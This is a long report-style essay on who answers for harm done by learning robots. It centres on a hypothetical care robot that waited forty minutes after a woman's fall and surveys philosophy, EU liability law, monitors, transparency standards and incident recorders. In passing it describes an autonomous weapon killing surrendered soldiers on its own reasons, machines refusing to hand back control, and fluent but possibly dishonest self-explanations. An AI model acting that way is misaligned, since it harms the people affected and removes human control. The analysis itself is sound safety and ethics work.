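Matthias thinks that responsibility for harm caused by an ordinary machine can be decided from its operating manual. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. No manual, however, can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias does not think society can realistically give up such machines, so he concludes that it will have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

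This argument doesn't fit Irene's robot well if its training ended before the sale. Its developers chose to penalise needless calls, could predict that this would make late calls more likely, and could have tested the robot in the dark. The case would be more like the galloping dog if the robot had kept learning in her flat. Suppose she told it to go away whenever it drove up to her bed at night, and over one winter it learned to leave her alone for longer and longer, without anyone choosing the forty-minute delay.

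Even then, whether premise 2 is true depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. The makers could have predicted that some robots that learn from complaints would learn to keep away too long, but not that this robot would wait forty minutes on this night. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts work is no guarantee against errors. But we often blame people for risks they knew only as statistics. For example, we blame a drunk driver for the risk he takes, even though he does not know whether he will hit anyone.

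### Sparrow's weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about war. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for attackers. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns for itself, the more they resemble parents whose children have left home.
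- The commanding officer gave an order, but the order did not determine which targets the machine chose.
- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires the ability to suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but not enough to answer for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Matthias, by contrast, wanted society to cope with this gap in responsibility.

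Sparrow's conclusion does not carry over easily to Irene's robot. He thinks we owe it to our enemies that somebody answers for killing them, whereas in peacetime people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. The weapon he describes also has more autonomy than her robot, since it acts on ends that are in some sense its own. He grants that using a weapon that is merely hard to predict may be close enough to firing long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire answers for shells that land off target. Irene's robot is merely hard to predict, so by Sparrow's comparison, whoever put it in her flat would answer for what it does there.

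In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke rejects Sparrow's conclusion even for weapons, and argues that militaries can use the chain of command to assign responsibility. A home-care robot has no chain of command. The developer, the care company and the installer have contracts with one another, and each can blame someone else.

### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, address this problem by setting two conditions for designers to meet. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that people can always trace the outcome of the system's operations to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

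This is closer to what this report calls responsibility tracing than to a demand for better logs. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who could not control his car properly when it crashed. We trace his responsibility back to the moment he decided to drink, knowing that he would drive. For a robot, someone must have been in a position to understand what the machine could do and that other people could fairly hold her to account for it.

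Even a perfect log does not ensure that such a person exists. Suppose the developers knew how poor the robot's vision was in the dark, but assumed that clients would leave a light on. The care company knew that its clients slept with the lights off, but not how poor the robot's vision was. The installer knew neither. Together they had all the facts, but none of them alone could have foreseen the outcome. The condition would arguably fail even if the log contained every number from that night. Now suppose that a safety manager at the care company had tested the robot in dark hallways, knew how long it might wait, and approved it for Irene anyway. The outcome would trace back to her even if the recorder had burned out.

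A company could abuse the tracing condition by appointing somebody to take the blame. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* repeats Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated system takes the blame for a design she had no say in. The condition guards against this to some extent, because a manager who never had access to the test results does not satisfy it. It is harder to ensure that somebody always does. If people trip over a robot because of its colour, and nobody had thought of colour as a safety matter, it is doubtful that anyone was in a position to understand the danger.

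### Whether people keep all the responsibility

Nobody blames a mousetrap for closing, even though it closes without anybody touching it. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Hew extends this idea into a general test of whether a machine is responsible for what it does. The test is to identify who or what supplied the machine's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain ends with people outside the machine, those people bear all of the responsibility and the machine bears none. The same applies to a learned controller, because people wrote the procedure that changes its numbers.

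Hew accepts Matthias's point that some machines are unpredictable, and assigns responsibility to the people who choose to build or use them. Hew therefore rejects premise 1, at least if "knowing the relevant facts" means foreseeing the particular outcome.

One difficulty is that people may not be fully responsible even if the machine bears no responsibility. A storm bears no responsibility for the roofs it tears off, and often no human does either. People are fully responsible for what a mousetrap does because they know what it will do, but whether they know this about learning machines is in dispute. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018) argues that a robot does not care about anything, so holding it to account achieves nothing beyond changing its program. It concludes that people must trace responsibility to humans. Its claim about robots seems right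 for present ones, but it does not guarantee that a human is responsible.

The other difficulty is that Irene helped to supply the robot's rules if it learned to keep away because she kept sending it away, and it would be absurd to hold her partly responsible for her own forty minutes. Hew could reply that how to divide responsibility among the humans is a separate question, which the paper does leave open, but Irene's daughter is asking that question.

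### Deploying it was the act

A better reply, to my mind the best of them in substance, does not depend on where a machine's rules come from.

The people who put an unpredictable machine into service had control over whether to take the risk, and they answer for that decision even if they did not foresee what the machine would do. Danaher reports a strong version of this view from Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people lose no responsibility by delegating. On this view, hospital managers who let a machine decide which treatments to fund are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves.

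Applied to Irene, the reply means investigators need to know whether it was reasonable to install this robot in this flat. They may be able to tell from test reports, contracts and emails from before the accident, even if nobody ever explains the controller. Suppose tests had shown that the robot calls promptly after 98 falls out of 100, and that Irene would otherwise have had nobody at night. Then installing it was probably right, and the care company owes her an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it hardly deserves blame. If nobody had tested the robot in the dark, somebody deserves blame for skipping that test.

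### Whether the gap is new

Responsibility was hard to assign even before machines could learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, assigning it gets harder as technology gets more complex. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Animals are an even older example. If Irene had kept a dog trained to bark when she fell, and the dog had slept through her fall, few people would have spoken of a responsibility gap.

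This does not refute any of Matthias's three premises. It is only a reason to doubt that their conclusion should alarm anyone, and he could answer that such cases are becoming much more common. A dog that sleeps through someone's fall affects one household, but the same robot controller may be used in thousands of homes with dark hallways.

According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap at all. If we can trace responsibility to a human, nothing is missing, and if there is no fitting person to hold responsible, the demand for one was mistaken. Tigard may be right about blame, but someone would still have to pay for Irene's care.

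### Gaps worth having

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that some of them are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and a person wrongs somebody whatever she does. A doctor who has time to save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice. She may feel guilty for years, and others may blame her unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it. But people gain this relief only if they don't then hold a human responsible for the machine's choice.

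He replies to Di Nucci that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is agonising. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field, for example, do well to ask an arbitrator so that they no longer have to settle it themselves. He recognises the danger that companies will call an ordinary decision tragic to escape responsibility for it, and he wants open discussion before anyone delegates. He also limits the argument to systems that people have good reason to think reliable.

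Suppose Irene and another of the care company's clients fall in the same minute, and the company has only one night nurse. A well-tested program sends the nurse to the other client, and Irene waits forty minutes. It would be reasonable to blame nobody, and a relief to the dispatcher who would otherwise have had to choose. But in the original story, the robot scored waiting above calling when a call would have been very little trouble. No obligation to anybody else kept it from calling, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in that case. Trading off false alarms against late calls was harder, but people did that when they designed the robot, with time to think, and they can answer for it.

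### Liability without fault

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which is the weakest part of his argument. His first premise is plausible for blame, but it is false for liability in many legal systems, where strict liability sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented.

The European Union has applied strict liability to manufacturers since its Product Liability Directive of 1985. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A revised directive, 2024/2853, has been in force since December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If the care company's robot went on the market in November 2026, the old rules still apply to it.

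The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, whereas Matthias thought that unpredictability excused the manufacturer.

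Irene would therefore not have to find out why the controller made the robot wait. She would have to convince a court that people can expect a home-care robot not to leave somebody on the floor for forty minutes. That should not be difficult if the maker advertised the robot as a fall detector, but it would be difficult if the maker sold it only to remind her when to take her medicine.

She still needs evidence, most of which the manufacturer holds. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also tells courts to presume some things in her favour:

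| What Irene establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
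| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for a learned controller. According to the preamble, a claimant need not explain the particular characteristics of an AI system to show that proof is excessively difficult. She must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, but a simple experiment might be enough, such as timing the robot while someone lies in the dark hallway.

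The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence reflects part of Matthias's concern with foresight, but it is much stricter because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this manufacturer happened to know. The delay was discoverable, since one night of testing with the lights off would have revealed it.

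Two problems remain for Irene. The robot did not make her fall, so the manufacturer would owe her nothing for the hip itself, and a doctor would have to estimate how much more harm forty minutes of cold did than five would have, which no recorder in the robot can measure. The directive also mainly concerns manufacturers and others who supply the product, so if her daughter blames the installer for not checking the hallway, she will generally have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier where AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

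### Compensation and blame

Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has paid towards treatment and support after accidental injuries, whoever caused them, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme would help with Irene's broken hip, which the European manufacturer would not have to pay for, and nobody would need to establish whether the robot was defective. Danaher suggests a similar but smaller scheme, with social insurance funds covering unexpected harm from machines that make tragic choices. But a manufacturer that doesn't have to fear lawsuits has less reason to improve the robot, and no claim for damages would force it to open its files, so regulators would have to apply that pressure instead.

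Compensation does not settle who is to blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer who tested the robot for years pays the same as one who never tested it, and in both cases the money may come from an insurer. Strict liability does answer part of Sparrow's worry. It would be unjust to punish an officer for something he could not control, but it is much less unjust to make a company pay for the harm its robots do, since it profits from selling them and can include the cost in the price. The daughter may still feel cheated if the company settles the claim and never tells her what happened.

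People can also deserve blame when there is nothing to compensate. St Amant and colleagues describe a driver who regularly rolls through a stop sign, as nearly all his neighbours do. If he one day injures a child who runs out, he will rightly blame himself, though his neighbours have been just as negligent and were only luckier. Suppose Irene's installer skipped the night-time check in fifty flats, and only Irene fell. He was equally careless in all fifty. Only Irene has a claim, but the care company should send him back to the other forty-nine to do the check.

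## What engineers can do with partial rules and partial traces

Irene's installer skipped a night-time check that would have taken a few minutes and required no theory of ethics. Engineers have several other measures like this, each of which handles only some of the cases that rules leave open or fills only some of the gaps in a record.

### Narrowing the conditions

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want a machine to do and what they have managed to specify. Engineers can shrink this gap by running the machine only where the specification is good. Carmakers restrict automated motorway driving to certain stretches of road in certain weather, with no overtaking, and restrict automated city driving to areas for which they have detailed maps and test data. Engineers then don't need to write a rule for a snowy mountain pass, because the car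 never drives there. Burton and colleagues point out that these restrictions also reduce what the car can do.

A robot that works only in good light could be of no benefit to Irene, because it would not have been working in the dark hallway at ten past two, when she needed it most. Her engineers can change the flat instead. A lamp with a motion sensor costs little and would light the hallway, so that the robot works in conditions in which they have tested it. Burton and colleagues describe a similar plan for roads, where traffic lights would transmit their state to cars so that the cars rely less on cameras.

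Someone or something also has to detect when the robot is outside its limits. A light sensor can detect whether the hallway is bright enough. But if the limit is "only for people who can judge their own needs", someone has to decide whether Irene can do so tonight, which raises the difficulty with general terms again. The makers must also choose what the robot does when it reaches a limit. Some automated cars hand control back to a driver, but at night there is nobody in the flat to take over. If the bulb fails, the robot could at least alert the call centre that it cannot detect a fall in the hallway, and the centre could phone Irene before she goes to bed.

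### A monitor that can overrule the controller

A run-time monitor is a small, separate program that checks a few quantities while the robot operates and can overrule the main controller. Engineers can thoroughly check a monitor with a hundred lines of code, even though they may be unable to verify a learned controller with millions of numbers. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach as using simplicity to control complexity.

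Here is a monitor that keeps Irene's robot from running into her. A scanner measures the distance *d* to the nearest thing ahead, and the monitor brakes the wheels whenever

*d < vt + v² / (2a) + m*

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the time it takes to react, *a* is how hard it brakes and *m* is a safety margin. At half a metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 1 metre per second squared and a margin of 10 centimetres, the robot brakes when something is less than about 33 centimetres away. This works whatever path the controller has planned, as long as the scanner detects the obstacle. If its beam sweeps the room 20 centimetres above the floor, it may pass over Irene's outstretched arm.

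Stopping is not always safe, either. In the staged accident with a wearable robot, the device lost power while its wearer, Paul, was lifting a box. The frozen arms kept him from protecting his face, and the paramedic could not move his injured arm. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the device from freezing under load when the power fails. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) recommends that designers specify a safe mode, meaning how a robot behaves when its autonomous operation is off. With Irene's robot, the danger is inaction, so its monitor has to start an action.

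The robot could call the centre if a thud is followed by two minutes without movement or a reply. It should not react to a single image, because image classifiers can be erratic. Burton and colleagues give the example of a program that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83 per cent in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person could not tell the two frames apart. Using several readings evens out such jumps, but people have to choose how long the robot should wait for them.

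A monitor also helps less if it depends on the same parts as the thing it monitors. The fictional robot in *Robot Accident Investigation* could learn that Rose had fallen by hearing her call, by detecting the fall with its own sensors, or from signals sent by sensors around the flat or by her bracelet. But the signals from the flat's sensors and the bracelet reached the robot through the home hub, which it also needed to raise the alarm. With that connection down, it could not have called for help even if it had heard her. The investigators recommended a second link over the mobile network. They also wanted the robot to tell a maintenance engineer when it lost its connection, because its spoken requests for help had gone to Rose, who probably did not understand them.

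The designers must still decide who can overrule the monitor. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) ask researchers to specify when a user may switch off a robot's functions, and whether the robot should ever be able to prevent it. For Irene's robot, the designers must decide when she may cancel a call, which again raises the conflict between respecting her refusals and keeping her safe.

### Assessing ethical risks

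Limits and monitors deal with dangers the designers already know about. To find others, designers can do an ethical risk assessment, in which they list the ways a robot could wrong or harm people, choose a measure against each, and decide how to check that the measure works. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes a guide to this, BS 8611, whose second edition replaced the first in March 2023. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) explains that ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, the first edition listed 20 hazards and risks under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental.

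The best worked example is an assessment of a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for a voice, reported in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021). The assessors found ordinary dangers, such as tripping over the bear or its battery overheating. They also found that a child might come to believe the bear cares for her, that her parents might trust it too much, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. They recommended adding a recorder.

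A short assessment of Irene's robot might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Measure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust | Her daughter stops phoning in the evening | Tell her how often the robot misses a fall, and where | Ask her a month later what she expects it to do |
| Deception | Irene believes that the robot worries about her | Remove phrases such as "I was worried" | Ask users what they think the robot feels |
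| Loss of privacy | Strangers see her undressed | Delete images after a few days | Inspect the memory afterwards |
| No usable record | Nobody learns why a call came late | Fit a recorder | Stage a late call and try to explain it from the record |

The measures in the last two rows conflict, and the assessment does not determine how much of Irene's privacy to give up for a better record. A designer also cannot fail the assessment as they could fail a crash test. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) describes BS 8611 as guidance, not a code of practice. The assessment also depends on the assessors' imagination, since a list of 20 hazards reminds them of deception and addiction but probably not of grey paint.

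### Trials with people

The trials that Héder recommends have the advantage that they can reveal problems whose causes nobody named beforehand. If people keep tripping over the grey robot in a dim corridor, the engineers will see it happen even if nobody had considered the robot's colour.

Trials are less useful for showing that a failure is rare. Suppose volunteers, some in dressing gowns, fall onto mats in dark hallways and behind sofas, and the robot calls for help promptly every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 60 falls without a failure, the engineers can be fairly confident only that the robot misses fewer than 1 fall in 20. To be as confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, they need about 300 falls without a failure.

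Even this assumes that the staged falls resemble real ones. A young volunteer who lowers himself onto a mat makes a different sound from an 81-year-old woman hitting a carpet, and it would be unethical to ask Irene to fall for a test. Engineers must also restart the count when an update changes the controller, unless they can show that the change does not affect how the robot handles falls.

After the sale, the company can learn from failures that happened to hurt nobody. *Robot Accident Investigation* reports that the English National Health Service receives over two million reports of safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000, or about one in 40, involve moderate to severe harm or death. Airlines and hospitals routinely investigate minor incidents too. A care company that investigated every late call, including those where the client got up unhurt, might have discovered the problem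 with dark hallways before Irene fell.

### Levels of transparency

To investigate a late call, the company needs information that the manufacturer may not have built the robot to provide. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7001, a standard for providing such information, in 2022. The 2021 draft, which Winfield and colleagues describe, defines transparency as a transfer of information from a machine or its designers to a particular person. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the machine did, and in a form that person can understand.

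The draft has a separate scale for each of the five groups that Winfield had distinguished, from users and bystanders to investigators and lawyers. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. This is a shortened version of the scales for robots' users and for investigators:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings for playback |
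| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

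At level 1, Irene gets a manual, which could warn her that the robot may miss a fall in the dark. At level 4, she can ask the robot, "What would you do if I fell down?" If it replies, "I would call for help," that is true in her lit kitchen but not in her hallway at night. To answer accurately, the robot would need information about its weaknesses, which its makers have only if they looked for them. The manual could therefore be more useful to her than the conversation.

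An assessor decides whether a robot reaches a level by checking for the required feature. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer either question fluently, so the feature is easy to supply, but testing whether the answer is honest still takes experiments like those on driving models. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident.

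A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and providing a manual is enough to reach that level. A buyer should therefore ask what level the robot reaches for each group. Designers can also use the scales to justify what they leave out. In another invented example, the makers of a hospital vacuum cleaner stop at level 3 for investigators because the machine has only a few behaviours and does not learn. A company that sells a home-care robot with a controller that keeps learning could not give either reason.

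### The recorder in staged accidents

A log can reach level 3 for investigators only if a standard for such logs exists, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield and colleagues built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, and their draft specification for the ethical black box followed in 2022.

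In Winfield and colleagues' draft, one record gives the dates and times of the oldest and newest entries, so investigators can tell at once whether the memory still covers the night of the incident. An entry for a decision has a four-digit code and an optional short text giving the reason. The example entry for a wheeled robot that turned left has the code 0020 and the text "obstacle detected".

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expressed the hope that a log of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is realistic for the handwritten version of Irene's robot, which could store the code for "drive closer" with the text "estimate 0.7, threshold 0.8". The learned controller could store only its two scores in place of that text.

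The team then tried the recorder in mock accidents. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the project's own website, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot in Bristol in July 2022. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the log, and correctly worked out what part the robot had played. The Oxford case, in June 2023, involved a girl who was distressed about her robot dog after a software virus changed its behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, in which the investigators found the cause.

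The accident with the wearable robot followed in February 2024. The investigators established that the robot had lost power, but not whether Paul had pushed his colleague. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they learned from the discussion afterwards that a row of zeros can also mean the recorder has failed. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is on and working. This log had no heartbeat, so Paul's testimony that the device had stopped responding to his movements made the investigators' conclusion safer.

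The investigators also struggled to interpret the log and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it, which level 5 of the IEEE draft requires. Afterwards, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

The organisers of a mock accident know the true cause, so they can check the investigators' answer, which is rarely possible after a real accident. However, Carl Macrae, who led the investigation of the wearable robot, had co-written the team's framework, so the exercise does not show how well an outsider could use it. The causes were also fairly easy to investigate. Cut power and a virus are faults, and the Pepper robot followed a predefined program. As the team describes them, none of the three cases required investigators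 to explain why a learned controller in working order had made a poor choice, as Irene's does.

### What the law requires makers to record

The draft specification is voluntary. These are the main legal duties in Europe:

| Rule | Date | What the machine must record | How long the data last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, on software | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Interventions in safety software and the versions uploaded after sale | Five years after each upload |
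| The same regulation, on decisions | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Data on the safety-related decisions of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" | One year |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | At least six months, under Articles 19 and 26 |
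| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | When the system was switched on or off, requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | Until newer entries overwrite them, subject to national law |
| UN Regulation 160, on event data recorders | In force since September 2021 | Speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash | Until a later event overwrites them, with protection for severe crashes |

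The AI Act's duties for the listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to Irene's case, but it may help her little. It excludes some household appliances, so a manufacturer might argue that her robot is not machinery in the legal sense. The duty to record decisions covers safety functions, which clearly include stopping before the robot hits her but may not include calling for help after a fall it did not cause. It is also debatable whether a controller that stopped learning before the sale is "self-evolving". The recorded data serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, so Irene's daughter could not demand them under this law. She would have to go through a court, or Irene could request a copy of her own personal data under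 data protection law.

Article 12 is broader but less specific. It requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, at a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. It lists the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Manufacturers have to work out whether a robot that waits has produced an "event", at least until technical standards settle it.

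The UN rules for cars are the most exact, and the two recorders they cover store different data. The lane-keeping recorder shows whether the system or the driver was in control. It doesn't store how the software classifies objects, so it would not have shown how Uber's software classified the woman in Tempe. The crash recorder must save its data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, when an airbag or similar restraint fires, or when a device that protects pedestrians is triggered, if the car has one. The car in Tempe slowed too little on impact to meet the first condition.

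### A trace for Irene's robot

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues argue that privacy matters more for social robots than for cars, because social robots deal with people closely and can record and transmit what they sense. A home robot's recorder should therefore differ from a car's. Under the following specification, the robot keeps small entries that reveal little for a long time and more revealing ones for three days.

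| Entry | How often | Kept for | Who may read it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and self-test of camera, microphones, battery and phone line | Every 10 seconds | One year | Irene, care company, manufacturer | Was the robot able to detect a fall and call? |
| Exact copy of the program and its settings | At every change | While in use and five years after | Manufacturer, investigators | Which controller made the choice? |
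| Choice made, with the scores of all the options, including waiting | Twice a second | One year | Irene, care company, investigators | What did it do, and what did it nearly do? |
| The images and sound levels that the controller received, in order | Twice a second | Three days | Investigators, with Irene's key | What did it have to go on? |
| Full camera image | Every 10 seconds | Three days | Investigators, with Irene's key | Did the controller's small image leave out something important? |
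| Wheel movements, motor currents and bumper contacts | Ten times a second | Three days | Irene, investigators | Did the robot touch her? |
| Its questions to her, with the next 10 seconds of sound | At each question | Three days | Irene, and investigators with her key | Did she refuse, and did it mishear her? |
| Calls made and answered | At each call | One year | Irene, care company, investigators | When did people learn that she needed help? |

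The entry for choices includes waiting, which a log of rescues would leave out. The bumper entry is there because, in one version of Rose's accident, she has bruises on her legs consistent with the robot having hit them. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews, based on that version, with people who played witnesses.

Suppose the controller shrinks each image to 320 by 240 grey pixels, at one byte per pixel. Storing two of these a second takes about 13 gigabytes a day, and the full images add 2.7. The other entries are small, so three days fit into 64 gigabytes. The small images are stored without lossy compression, exactly as the controller used them, so engineers can use them for a replay.

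A loud thud, an unanswered question, a failed self-test or a call automatically stops the robot from deleting the recording after three days, which would otherwise be too soon. Irene, her daughter or the call centre can also stop the deletion by pressing a button. These triggers work even if the robot has not recognised a fall. The daughter can save the recording without being able to watch it, because the images can be decrypted only with Irene's key or the key of someone Irene has named. If nobody opens an inquiry within 30 days, the robot deletes the saved data.

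The manufacturer should not be able to rewrite the log either. Once an hour, the robot computes a short number from all its new entries and sends it to an independent body. If anyone alters an entry later, the number computed from the log will no longer match the one that body holds. The images stay in the flat unless there is an inquiry.

On the night of the fall, the thud at 2:10 would have stopped the deletion. Investigators would have learned that the camera and phone line were working, that waiting had scored above calling, and which version of the controller had computed the scores. With the images, they could have tested whether the robot waited because it had a poor view or because it was night. A regulator may or may not accept a year of scores without a year of images, so a cautious company might have to ask Irene for more data.

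Suppose the robot drove up to Irene at 2:11 and asked whether she was all right. A perfect recorder would capture the question and ten seconds of silence, but not the reason for the silence. She may have been too dazed to speak, or she may have heard the question and not wanted strangers to find her on the floor in her nightdress. By morning, even Irene may not remember which it was.

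## How people can deliberate about what rules leave open

People can discuss many of the choices that rules leave open before a robot has to act, provided somebody notices those choices. On the day the robot arrived, when Irene was rested and dressed, somebody could have asked her whether she would mind strangers finding her on the floor in her nightdress.

### Why CERNA wrote no new standards

CERNA, an ethics commission, thought it would be futile to respond to incomplete rules by writing better ones, because people were taking up robots in ways that nobody had foreseen. Grinbaum and colleagues compare robots with cars. When cars were new, it was hard to imagine a traffic jam, and nobody knows yet whether drones and driverless cars will change public space as much as cars did. Rules based on current moral judgement might therefore soon be obsolete.

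This seems to me a better argument for revising rules than for not writing any. BSI published its guide to ethical risks in 2016 and revised it in 2023. The application of a value also goes out of date more often than the value itself. Irene's right to refuse medicine is older than any robot, but until recently nobody had to decide whether a machine in her kitchen may tell her daughter that she refused. Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher who helped to write CERNA's report, seems to agree about the values. In *Randomness*, an interview on the website of the French telecoms company Orange, he recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas searched for years for a new ethics of technology without finding one. Even CERNA set at least one norm, telling researchers who enhance healthy people with robotic devices that the effects must be reversible.

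For what the rules leave open, it proposed that research institutions set up ethics committees to deal with practical questions case by case, as in the life sciences, and that researchers consult them while a project is running. It also proposed that if a robot may greatly affect its users' lives, researchers deliberate with those users from the design stage onwards. Researchers should document what the robot can and cannot do, and listen to feedback from everyone between developer and user.

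They should also decide explicitly who has control. A person may need to take over from the machine, but the machine may also need to take over from a person, or refuse to return control to an operator impaired by stress or overwork. Grinbaum and colleagues ask whether objective, measurable criteria exist for such a takeover. In a private home, according to CERNA, the answer depends on whether the user's body or judgement is failing.

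These recommendations apply only to researchers and engineers who are preparing, designing or carrying out a research project. They don't cover a care company that buys finished robots, though it could use the same procedure.

### The refused dose

Suppose Irene refuses her heart medicine one evening. Should the robot tell anyone? Susan and Michael Anderson have programmed a small Nao robot to decide for itself whether to remind a patient again and whether to report her. Irene's manufacturer instead takes the question to a committee before anyone writes the program. Irene sits on it with another client, her daughter, a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a manager from the care company. (The committee is as invented as Irene.)

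They could start with the questions in *Research ethics in digital science*, a tutorial by Tessier (2023), another of the CERNA report's authors. The tutorial applies such questions to a project that puts tiny robots into beehives to influence the queen and improve pollination. The EU directive on animal experiments does not cover insects, so it did not restrict the project. Tessier nevertheless found that the project might defeat its own purpose. The robots could disrupt the hive, and if they did produce more honeybees, these could crowd out wild bees.

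Tessier asks what people want a device to do and "in the name of what", whether a program can capture the task, what side effects the device may have, and who controls the data. Irene's committee might answer like this. The daughter wants reports for her mother's safety. The manager admits that the company would also like proof that the robot reminded Irene. The engineer says the robot can detect a "no" but often cannot tell "never" from "not while I'm eating". Irene says that if the robot tells on her, she will say yes and drop the pill in a flowerpot. That would be worse than no reports, because the nurse would believe Irene had taken the pill.

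| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter about every refusal | She can phone the same evening | Irene may start hiding pills |
| Tell nobody | Irene keeps her privacy | Nobody notices a dangerous gap |
| Tell the nurse after two missed doses | A professional judges whether it matters | With some medicines, one missed dose is too many |
| Let Irene choose for each medicine | She decides what others learn about her | She may choose on a bad day |

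They settle on a mixture. Irene and the doctor decide how many missed doses matter for each medicine. When Irene misses that many, the robot tells her first and then informs the nurse, not the daughter. Irene can change the settings with the nurse. She cannot cancel a message once it is due, but she can add her reasons to it. If she seems confused, the nurse, not the robot, decides what to do.

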